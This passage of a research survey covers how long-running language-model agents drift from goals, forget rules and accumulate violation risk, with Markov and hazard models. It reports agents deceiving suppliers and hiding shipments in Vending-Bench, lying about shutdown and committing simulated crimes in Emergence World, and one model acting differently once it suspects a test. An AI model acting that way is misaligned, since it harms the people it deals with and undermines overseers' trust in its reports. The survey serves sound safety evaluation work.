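*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured drift through an agent's actions. The agent manages a fund in a simulated stock market, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start, sets a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. At each step, which represents three months, the agent reads the latest prices and news and can buy or sell stocks. Every stock suits either the emissions goal or a competing profit goal, but not both.

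The main score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent invests according to its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score measures how much of the portfolio remains in stocks the agent should have sold.

In one experiment, the agent received news articles and emails favoring the competing goal for 30 steps, but none ordered it to change. The four models ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply stated a profit goal. Drift fell sharply when the prompt called profit the agent's "one and only goal".

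In another experiment, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to its emissions goal, then switch back to the goal itself. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Arike and colleagues report that it kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but this describes its purchases, which never departed from the goal in 240 runs. After the longest first phase combined with pressure, it scored 0.72 for failing to sell its old stocks. An agent can therefore take only correct new actions and still leave an earlier mistake uncorrected.

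To find out why a long first phase causes drift, Arike and colleagues changed one thing at a time:

- They replaced the whole first phase with one repeated token, which kept its length but removed its content. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so length alone explains little.
- They kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random text. Drift rose with the number of such replies, as if the agents were continuing the pattern in front of them.
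- They cleared the context but left the portfolio as it was. Drift no longer grew with the length of the first phase.

The agents therefore seem to continue whatever pattern of behavior fills their context. Arike and colleagues call the random-text result only suggestive, because most of its correlations with the models' original drift were not statistically significant. But the context-clearing result also supports this interpretation.

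Pattern-matching matters for long runs because it makes the exit rate from a habit depend on how long the agent has already kept it up. Suppose that an agent's chance of leaving a habit is 1/2 after one step, 1/3 after two, and 1/(n + 1) after n. Half of all stays then end after a single step, but one in 101 lasts for more than 100 steps. The average stay is infinitely long, although it is 5.2 steps if we count only the first 100 steps of each stay, and 9.8 if we count the first 10,000. The share of time the agent spends in the habit therefore keeps rising towards 100% as runs get longer. Nobody has measured how exit rates fall in real agents, so this only illustrates how slow, continued drift could arise.

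### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These models showed essentially no drift under 30 steps of pressure toward the competing goal, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

In a further test, GPT-4o mini drifted for 30 steps before a newer model took over with that history in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually drifted further. The thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally recognized the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal within ten steps.

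In terms of the on-task/off-task agent, the first experiment measures the entry rate and the second measures the exit rate. A tester who ran only the first would conclude that nearly all the newer models are equally safe, although their exit rates differ greatly. Even if ten runs of 30 steps show no lasting drift, the entry rate could still be as high as 1% per step, which would make almost every run of 1,000 steps drift at least once.

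The environment also affects drift. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent orders emergency-room patients and must put insured patients first despite pressure to prioritize the sickest. When newer models took over from a drifted GPT-4o mini in this simulation, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift at the end. They suggest that the main reason is the simpler task, because the agent only sorts a list, whereas the trading agent has more tools and possible actions.

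In more realistic coding work, drift can grow quickly. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 requests in random order and a rule that favored one value over another. The code comments contained arguments against the rule. In one case, the rule was to save time by not rechecking login tokens, and the comments contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule in all ten runs at first, but by step 9 it was breaking it in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke this rule.

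This drift was toward security, so some operators might welcome it. When the rule favored security, the agents mostly followed it despite comments arguing for convenience or efficiency. GPT-5 mini's violation rate leveled off at 100%, which shows that a plateau can be a bad result.

### Rules that fade and rules that vanish

In longer conversations, agents may keep following some rules but not others. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules that require an action with rules that forbid one. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% by turn 16 and 20% by turn 25, while compliance with required actions stayed at 100%. This may be because models continue patterns they see in their context. When a rule requires a certain line in every reply, each reply adds another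 example of compliance, but obeying a prohibition leaves no visible trace.

This decline continued well past the eight to ten turns that Dongre and colleagues studied, but the three data points don't show whether compliance eventually levels off. They fit both a curve that approaches a floor of about 10% and a decline that slows from 7% per turn in the first interval to 5.4% in the second. If the decline then continues at 5.4% per turn, compliance will be about 5% at turn 50 and 0.3% at turn 100. With the floor, it will be 11% and 10%, so testing at turn 100 would clearly distinguish the two curves.

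Agents can also lose a rule all at once when the surrounding program summarizes their history, as the first section described. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with seven models and nine tasks, each with a rule in the conversation and a later request to break it. The models never broke the rules while they could see them, but after a summary they broke them 30% of the time. The rate was 38% when the summary had dropped the rule and zero when it had kept it.

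How often agents broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which agent was used. Three agents broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time with summaries by GLM-5.1, and 33% to 93% of the time with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents most often broke rules specific to one organization, such as a ban on emailing outsiders. Models still mostly refused to do things like reveal a customer's social security number, because their training already discourages it.

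An evaluator who plots only the average violation rate over many runs can't tell sudden losses from gradual drift. In Chen's test, 300-word summaries kept the rule 88% of the time. If each further summary has the same independent chance of keeping it, about half of all runs will have lost the rule after five or six summaries and 72% after ten. The average violation rate then rises smoothly, although in any single run the rule is either present or gone.

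When Chen's program put the rule back into the context after every summary, which used about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero in all seven models. Reminders work well against drift caused by forgetting, but they may do less against drift caused by habit, since several of the models in the trading simulation recognized the correct goal and still failed to follow it.

### Drift in real coding sessions

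The best evidence for leveling off comes from much longer records. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user turns. The session they studied most closely has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At various points they copied the context, asked the copy a question such as which programming language it preferred, and then discarded the copy so that the test didn't affect the session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it matched the usual reserved style of an assistant. For comparison, they also asked the same questions after filler text of the same length.

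In the test across all 57 sessions, the change in style had appeared by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. Summaries made almost no difference (an average change of −0.03 points across 169 summaries). A single reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual style in nearly all models. Among models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed most, by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

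The experiment supports only limited conclusions about agents in general. The size of the change depended on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge, found an average change of 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, but among five judges, some averages were positive and others negative. The questions also measured style and stated preferences, not whether the agent followed rules.

Most importantly, the tested models usually read sessions that other models had produced, so a model's own changed behavior could not affect what it read next. Ding and colleagues note that they did not test this feedback for the 23 models in their main comparison. Their result shows that drift need not keep growing as a model reads a long history, but not that it will level off when an agent writes its own history. This same feedback made errors accumulate for imitation learners.

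### Telling a plateau from slow drift

The most obvious requirement is a longer test. If the noise on different turns is independent with standard deviation σ, the standard error of a straight-line trend over n turns is about 3.5σ/n^1.5. With the noise in Llama-3.1-70B's divergence, going from eight turns to 100 reduces the standard error from 0.66 to 0.015 per turn. If neighboring turns resemble each other, as they did for refusals, the evaluator needs more turns for the same precision.

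The evaluator should plot the rate of the behavior at each step, not its average over the run so far. Dongre and colleagues present a flattening running average as evidence of convergence, and Arike and colleagues' main score is also cumulative. But a running average flattens partly because each new step counts for less. If a behavior never occurs in the first 500 steps and always occurs in the next 500, its running average at the end is 50%. For this reason, Menon and colleagues based their score on the agent's current investments.

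Outside pressure should also stay constant during the test. In Dongre and colleagues' rewriting task, the user's requests grew more extreme from turn to turn, so a rise in divergence could have come from the requests rather than from a change in the model. Steady divergence could also have hidden an improvement in the model.

A stronger test starts some runs with a clean history and others with a history in which the agent has already drifted. In a two-state chain, the difference between the two groups' chances of drifted behavior is multiplied at every step by the chain's second eigenvalue, λ. If half the difference remains after ten steps, λ is about 0.93, and 1% will remain after about 66 steps. The evaluator can therefore estimate how fast the effect of the starting history fades without waiting for the process to settle.

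If the two groups meet and stay at the same level, drift has leveled off. If they meet and then keep rising together, something else is changing, such as the length of the context or the number of lost rules. If they stay apart, the agent either mixes very slowly or has more than one attractor. Menon and colleagues tested both kinds of start, but followed the models for only ten steps after they inherited a drifted history. Some models did not recover quickly, but ten steps were too few to show whether they would recover later.

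## Runs that end in failure or a safety violation

Long-run shares are useful for states that an agent enters and leaves many times, but not for events that nobody can undo, such as a data leak. If an agent runs forever and always has some minimum chance of leaking data, its long-run share of time in the leaked state is 100%, whether the leak happens after an hour or a century. An operator needs to know how likely a leak is before the task ends, and how soon it would come. Both are first-passage problems, which can be solved using a Markov chain with absorbing states.

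### Expected visits and final outcomes

Suppose that an agent's task ends when the agent either finishes it or leaks data. Until then the agent is either *working* or *exposed*, which means that it has sensitive data in its context. The transition probabilities, with illustrative numbers, are:

| Present state | Working | Exposed | Finished | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
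| Exposed | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The matrix Q holds the moves between the two non-final states, and R holds the moves into the two endings. Multiplying Q by itself t times gives the chance of being in each non-final state after t steps. Adding these chances over all t gives the expected number of visits to each state:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)^−1,

where I is the identity matrix. The last equality holds because multiplying the sum by I − Q cancels every term except I. Multiplying N by R then gives the chance of each ending.

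| Start | Expected steps working | Expected steps exposed | Chance of finishing | Chance of leaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 13.3 | 3.3 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Exposed | 6.7 | 6.7 | 86.7% | 13.3% |

For example, an agent that starts in the working state spends an average of 3.33 steps exposed. Each exposed step has a 2% chance of a leak, so the run has a 6.7% chance of ending in one.

The probability of each outcome within d steps is given by (I − Q^d)NR. The chance of a leak within the first ten steps is 2.1%, less than a third of the chance over the whole run, because the agent has to become exposed before a leak can happen.

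We can use the same calculation to compare possible fixes. Halving the chance of becoming exposed lowers the chance of an eventual leak from 6.7% to 4%, while doubling the chance of returning from exposed to working lowers it only to 5%.

### Violations by task type in SafetyDrift

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) applied this method to 357 runs of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated tasks, with each run lasting between 2 and 25 steps. At each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read and the most powerful kind of tool it had used so far, and whether its actions could be undone. They used twelve rules to convert these three labels into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For instance, reading credentials puts a run at the elevated level, and making an irreversible network request after reading sensitive data puts it at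 violated.

The share of runs that reached a violation depended almost entirely on the type of task:

| Task type | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 3% |
| System administration | 90 | 4% |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% |

The 100% needs careful interpretation because the labels depend on which tools the agent uses, not on what it writes. An email sent after reading sensitive data can count as a violation even if it contains none of that data. An agent that has to read client files and then write to the client can hardly avoid this. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the rule may inflate the rate for communication tasks.

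From 285 of the runs, they estimated one transition matrix for all task types together:

| Present level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 100% |

They conclude that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised. This result comes from the model's design. Every level can lead to a violation, and because the model has no state for a finished task, "violated" is the only level that a run never leaves. Any chain of this form gives a 100% probability of an eventual violation, however small the chances in the last column are.

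If an analyst drops the working/exposed agent's moves into "finished" and rescales each row to add up to 1, the calculated chance of a leak rises from 6.7% to 100%. Dhodapkar and Pishori say that the result applies only to agents that run indefinitely, and that real agents complete their tasks and stop. In their data, 151 of the 157 debugging and administration runs ended without a violation.

Some agents receive tasks indefinitely, and for them an eventual violation is plausible. How soon it happens depends on the type of task. If debugging agents have a 3% chance of a violation on each task, and tasks are independent, half of them would have a first violation within about 23 tasks. An agent on communication tasks would have one in its first task.

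### Why a mild state looked worse than a critical one

In the pooled matrix, an agent at the mild level has a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, while an agent at the critical level has only a 29.5% chance. Dhodapkar and Pishori found the expected order within each task type, with more risk at higher levels. Pooling the types reverses that order because mild steps came disproportionately from communication tasks, where violations were universal, while critical steps came from all four types.

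A simplified example with two types of task shows how this happens. Suppose that in communication tasks, a violation occurs within five steps after 85% of mild steps and 97% of critical steps, and that in technical tasks the rates are 1% and 4%. If half of all mild steps but only a quarter of critical steps come from communication tasks, the pooled rates are 43% for mild steps and 27% for critical steps, even though critical steps have the higher rate in both types of task.

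Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested whether the present level is enough to predict the next one. A model that used only the present level predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. A formal test rejected the Markov property, but they kept the model that used only the present level because the gain in accuracy was modest.

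High accuracy is easy to reach here because the most likely next level in every row of the matrix is the current one. A model that always picks the most likely level therefore predicts no change, which is usually right but useless for predicting a violation. Some of the apparent memory probably also comes from pooling different types of task, since a run's earlier levels give clues about its task type, much as earlier refusals gave clues about a conversation's topic.

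### Success and failure in one model

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, software whose model has one absorbing state for success and another for failure. TraceToChain can therefore estimate the probability that an agent will finish safely, which SafetyDrift's model cannot.

TraceToChain clusters steps by features such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. It uses the number of clusters that best separates the steps, typically producing a handful of states such as planning, calling a tool, retrying and reading an error message.

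It estimates the transition probabilities from counts of observed moves, adding 1 to every count so that no move has a probability of zero. This has little effect on the estimates for common moves but can dominate those for rare ones. With five clusters and two endings, a state that the agent visited 1,000 times without a single failure gets a failure probability of 1/1,007 per step. An agent that spent 1,000 steps in that state would have a 63% chance of failing, and all of that risk comes from the added count. An evaluator of rare violations should therefore check how much a forecast changes with a smaller added count.

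TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests described in the first section, one of the times to success and one for memory beyond the present state. Both tests are needed. In 15 sets of simulated runs where the next step depended on the previous two, the success-time test accepted every chain and the memory test rejected every one. Neither test directly checks the times of failures, which matter most for safety.

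SafetyDrift's chain would probably fail the memory test. Adding the previous level improved the average log-likelihood by 0.085 per step. Over the 2,375 transitions used for the matrix, this amounts to about 400 points on the test's scale, which exceeds the penalty of at most 160 for the extra parameters.

The controlled traces in TraceToChain's validation all came from known absorbing chains, with noise added to the features. Its success on them shows that it can recover an absorbing chain when one generated the data, but not whether real agents' runs follow such a chain.

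### pass@k and pass^k

Two common benchmark scores describe repeated attempts at a task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives both from the eventual success probability S of a single attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − S)^k and pass^k = S^k.

For the working/exposed agent, S is 93.3%. Over five tasks, pass^5, the chance that all five succeed, is 71%, while pass@5, the chance that at least one succeeds, is only about one in 760,000 short of 100%. Pass^k is the relevant score for safety because four successful tasks do not make up for a leak in the fifth.

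These formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite a benchmark of retail tasks on which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of 25%. The formula would give 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured figure is probably higher because the agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that such differences between tasks can only raise pass^k above S^k, and recommends using the gap between the two to detect them.

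### A half-life for agents

An absorbing chain needs states and counts. A simpler approach leaves out what the agent is doing and models only the hazard, the chance that a run fails at the next moment if it has not failed yet.

The best-known data come from METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

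Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is constant for each minute of human time. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. The chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task that an agent completes with probability p has length

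h × ln(p)/ln(0.5).

For p = 99% the factor is 0.0145, so a horizon of 27 hours at 50% implies about 23 minutes at 99%.

Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks and that failing any of them fails the whole task. This would also mean that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Ord's model roughly matched METR's data at the time. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the figure was 25%. But this is a weak check because METR fits one two-parameter curve to each agent's results. METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon is therefore not a fully independent estimate.

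These figures are of limited use in a safety forecast for two reasons. METR measures time by how long the work takes a human, so its hazard rates are per human minute, not per agent step. And most failures in METR's data are unfinished or incorrect work, which may follow a different pattern from leaks and deletions.

### Evidence that the hazard falls

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, in which the chance of success is

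exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, this change of shape has a large effect on the other horizons:

| Required chance of success | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
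|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data are not enough to tell which curve is right. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and because the result would depend heavily on the method.

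Even the 50% horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that these horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

### Falling hazard or unequal tasks?

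Pooling tasks of different difficulty can also produce a falling hazard, even when the hazard is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to a 2025 paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. The pooled hazard starts at about 0.38 per hour. Among ten-hour tasks, it falls to about 0.07 per hour because almost all the remaining successes are on the easier kind.

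Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. For any log-logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length, some mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even though the hazard rises within every task. Hamilton's values of k below 1 therefore cannot show that an agent gets safer as it works.

Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. Suppose each task has its own difficulty Z, and a run on a task of length t succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks. With a constant hazard (k = 1), requiring both runs to succeed halves the 50% horizon. With k = 0.6 it divides the horizon by 3.2, and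 with k = 1.5 by only 1.6.

When Zhao applied this test to METR's newer data, the median estimate across 20 models corresponded to a k of about 1.5, which means a rising hazard. For nine of the ten most capable models, the entire 95% interval was in the range for a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, this was true for none of the ten. No interval in the main analyses was entirely in the range for a falling hazard.

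This reading also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with arithmetic puzzles in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 puzzles eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short attempts (87%) and 573 of 800 long ones (72%). With gpt-oss-20b, on puzzles of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 32 percentage points.

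The assumption failed in these puzzles because the same steps were harder inside a longer task. In another experiment, with Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. If METR's longer tasks also include more material to read, they could be harder from the start, and the estimates of k would rise even if the hazard stayed constant during each run.

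However, the hazard did rise during at least some of the long puzzles. If it were constant in each puzzle, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. In Zhao's first experiment, the actual share was about 50 percentage points lower than that. When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its failure rate returned to the level of a 24-step puzzle. So a restart can lower the hazard, but only if something has checked the intermediate result.

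A single half-life is unlikely to describe an agent on all its work. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. In software engineering, the average share of subtasks completed fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

### What the shape does to a forecast

For an operator, the shape of the hazard matters most when extrapolating from short tests to long runs. Suppose that 1% of runs have a violation within 100 steps. The forecasts for longer runs are:

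| Shape of the hazard | Violation within 1,000 steps | Violation within 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 4% | 15% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 10% | 63% |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 27% | over 99.9% |

All three rows have the same 100-step result, so the timing of violations in the test can distinguish them but the total number cannot. With k = 0.6, about 66% of the violations in the first 100 steps come in the first 50, compared with 50% for a constant hazard and 35% for k = 1.5.

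Within the tested range, an evaluator doesn't have to assume a curve for the hazard. The hazard at step t is the number of runs with their first violation at that step, divided by the number of runs still going. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach to agents that can end a run by making a claim. It fits a separate baseline for each of 20 steps, and it counts agents that never make a claim as still going at step 20 instead of dropping them from the data.

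An evaluator who wants the chance of a violation per task should not treat finished tasks in the same way, because the calculation would then describe an agent that never finishes, as SafetyDrift's model does. The evaluator has to count finishing as a separate ending.

### When a violation becomes certain

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, give a bound that does not need a Markov chain or independent steps. Suppose that an agent has n opportunities to break a rule, and that at each one, whatever has happened so far, its chance of breaking the rule for the first time is at least ε. At most a fraction 1 − ε of the runs that are still safe remain safe after each opportunity, so the chance of no violation is at most

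(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 1/1,000, that is at most 37% after 1,000 opportunities and 0.005% after 10,000.

A violation can be certain even if the hazard falls towards zero, provided it falls slowly enough. If the hazard at opportunity k is 1/(k + 1), the chance of no violation after n opportunities is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. If the hazard is 1/(k + 1)², half of all runs never have a violation. Shen and colleagues prove that a violation is certain whenever the lower bounds on the hazard add up to infinity, as they do for 1/(k + 1) but not for 1/(k + 1)².

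Their experiment measured how often agents forget a rule in ordinary use. In each of 103 scenarios, the user sets a rule, such as asking before deleting emails, and later returns to the task. When a long conversation separated the two and nobody repeated the rule, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. The rate was 1.0% both when the task description repeated the rule and when the conversation was short. In 11.5% of matched pairs, the agent completed the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it.

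The bound requires ε to be a minimum hazard after every safe history, but 11.5% is an average over scenarios, so it can't be used as ε. Using it would imply at least a 71% chance of a violation after ten opportunities. If the agent always fails in some scenarios and never in others, however, repeating one scenario ten times gives a violation in only 11.5% of cases, because an agent that passes a scenario once will pass it every time.

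Failures seem to cluster in particular scenarios in the published results. Shen and colleagues ran each scenario five times and report a 95% interval for the violation rate of 6.4% to 17.1%. That interval is 10.7 points wide, compared with about 5.5 if all 515 results were independent and about 12.3 if each scenario always gave the same result. An agent that does the same job every day may therefore stay safe for a long time after passing a few tests, but one that meets ten different scenarios in a run would still have about a 71% chance of a violation.

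## Agents left running for days and weeks

Few published experiments run agents for days. In the ones that do, agents change one another's behavior, and their memories and surroundings change during the run. A Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities leaves out these effects.

### Five simulated towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days each. Each town had ten agents, and all five towns had the same roles, starting conditions and rules against theft, violence and arson. The agents had more than 120 tools, kept memories and diaries, and could pass new rules with 70% of the vote. Their energy fell constantly, recharging it cost credits, and agents died if their energy reached zero. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four models.

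The crime totals below count successful punches, thefts and arson. They come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own summary of the experiment.

| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favor |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crime still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All dead after about four days |
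| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All dead within seven days |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Crime leveled off when seven agents had died |

The prompt encouraged some of this by listing punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, though it also labeled physical violence as criminal.

Once every agent in a town has died, no more crimes can occur, so the totals depend on how long each town lasted. Gemini's town had almost four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it also lasted almost four times as long, and both had about 46 crimes per day with living agents. Deaths also affect the plateau in the mixed town. Losing seven of its ten agents would produce a plateau even without the saturated behavior or newly developed restraint that Akkil and colleagues suggest as explanations.

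### What the first week revealed

Akkil and colleagues report that the towns separated within the first week, and suggest that early data could forecast how a long run will end. Their daily counts only partly support this. A language model produced the counts by flagging possible violations, and they include attempts and some false alarms. On the first day, Grok's town had 51 flags, compared with 14 in Gemini's, 5 in the mixed town and none in the other two.

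The number of flags was harder to predict. Gemini's town had 249 after seven days. At that pace it would have had about 600 by the last of the 17 dates in the log, but it had 1,018.

The Claude town had no flags for nine days, then 29 in the last eight, from about six episodes. In 18 of the 29, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and would shut down, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The other 11 came from declared experiments in spreading false claims. If each of six episodes were equally likely to fall on any date, the chance of all six falling in the last eight days would be about 1%. A one-week test would have found no deception in this town, which ended with the most confirmed cases.

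### Behavior in the mixed town

Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed town. The rate went from 5.3% to 4.2% for Gemini agents, from 0.4% to 0.5% for GPT-5-mini agents, and from zero to 0.04% for Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the agents around it.

The evidence on Claude is limited. One agent, Kade, committed all three violations on the tenth day, against a Gemini agent that had twice burned down Kade's home. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town. Even if the three violations were independent, an agent with Kade's mixed-town rate would have a 26% chance of committing none in 1,826 actions.

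The drop for Grok is much larger. At the rate in Grok's own town, the Grok agents would have committed about 105 violations in their 2,277 actions in the mixed town, but they committed 10. However, the violations in Grok's own town came in chains of retaliation that began within hours of the start, so a few early fights could account for many of them.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same general outcome each time, which suggests that survival depends on the model. They don't give the number of runs or the spread, and every figure comes from one representative run per town. If each of the four single-model towns ran three times and was equally likely to survive or fail in each run, all the repeats would agree in all four towns only 0.4% of the time. Without the spread, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 683 and 352 crimes was due to chance.

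*Agent Drift*, a paper from January 2026, does not fill this gap, because its figures for how agents degrade over time are simulated projections.

### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, publishes results from repeated runs. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the program trims the context at 69,000 tokens, according to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

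Over five runs each, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 ± 1,074, Claude Opus 5 $11,182 ± 2,094, and Claude Opus 4.7 $10,937 ± 1,181. The two Claude models differ by $245, far less than either one's ± figure. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about four standard errors if the ± figures are standard deviations, but fewer than two if they are standard errors.

In the first version of the benchmark, every model had some runs that derailed. According to The Decoder, the agent usually misread its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then got stuck in a loop or gave up. Models rarely recovered, and the size of the context window made no difference. In one run, described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet imagined a cybercrime and emailed the FBI.

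Recent models earn far more than earlier ones, but they can still develop bad habits. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A written policy can outlast the conversation that produced it, so trimming the context may not end the habit.

A simulated year can also differ from a real one when the model responds to signs that it is in a simulation. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as staged. It placed only small orders and finished twelfth. Its transition probabilities could be quite different in a real business.

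### When one step lasts three weeks

An agent that monitors the news or delivers a daily report spends most of its time waiting. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on eight such tasks, using weeks of recorded news, market data and social media posts. The agents controlled when they woke up by choosing how long to sleep, writing a program that watched for events, or keeping a schedule of jobs.

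The best method depended on the task. On two tasks that used websites, agents that chose their own sleep sometimes skipped entire days, and scheduled jobs worked much better. But on a forecasting task, scheduled agents woke most often and kept pushing their predictions towards 0% or 100%, which made them overconfident.

In one run, Claude Haiku delivered its daily digest normally for a week, then slept for three weeks in a single step that took up about three quarters of the run. On the last day, it tried to deliver everything that was missing.

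Shares of steps therefore have to be converted into shares of time. If π(s) is the share of steps in state s and m(s) is how long such a step lasts on average, the share of time in s is

π(s)·m(s) ÷ the sum of π·m over all states.

Suppose that 99% of an agent's steps take an hour and 1% are week-long sleeps. The agent is then asleep 63% of the time.

Jin and colleagues also found that agents tended to keep the timing they chose at the start. On a task that involved predicting which Reddit posts would become popular, their typical sleep interval changed by less than an hour from week to week. A Qwen3.7-plus run that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. For each task, differences between repeated runs of the same setup accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or wake-up method did.

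On the Reddit task, it helped to start three copies of the agent, follow whichever had done best so far, and drop the others during the first week. When the models chose their own sleep times, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average score from 43 to 49 and Qwen3.7-plus's from 24 to 32. The method did not reliably help on a news task where early choices mattered less.

### When the transition probabilities change

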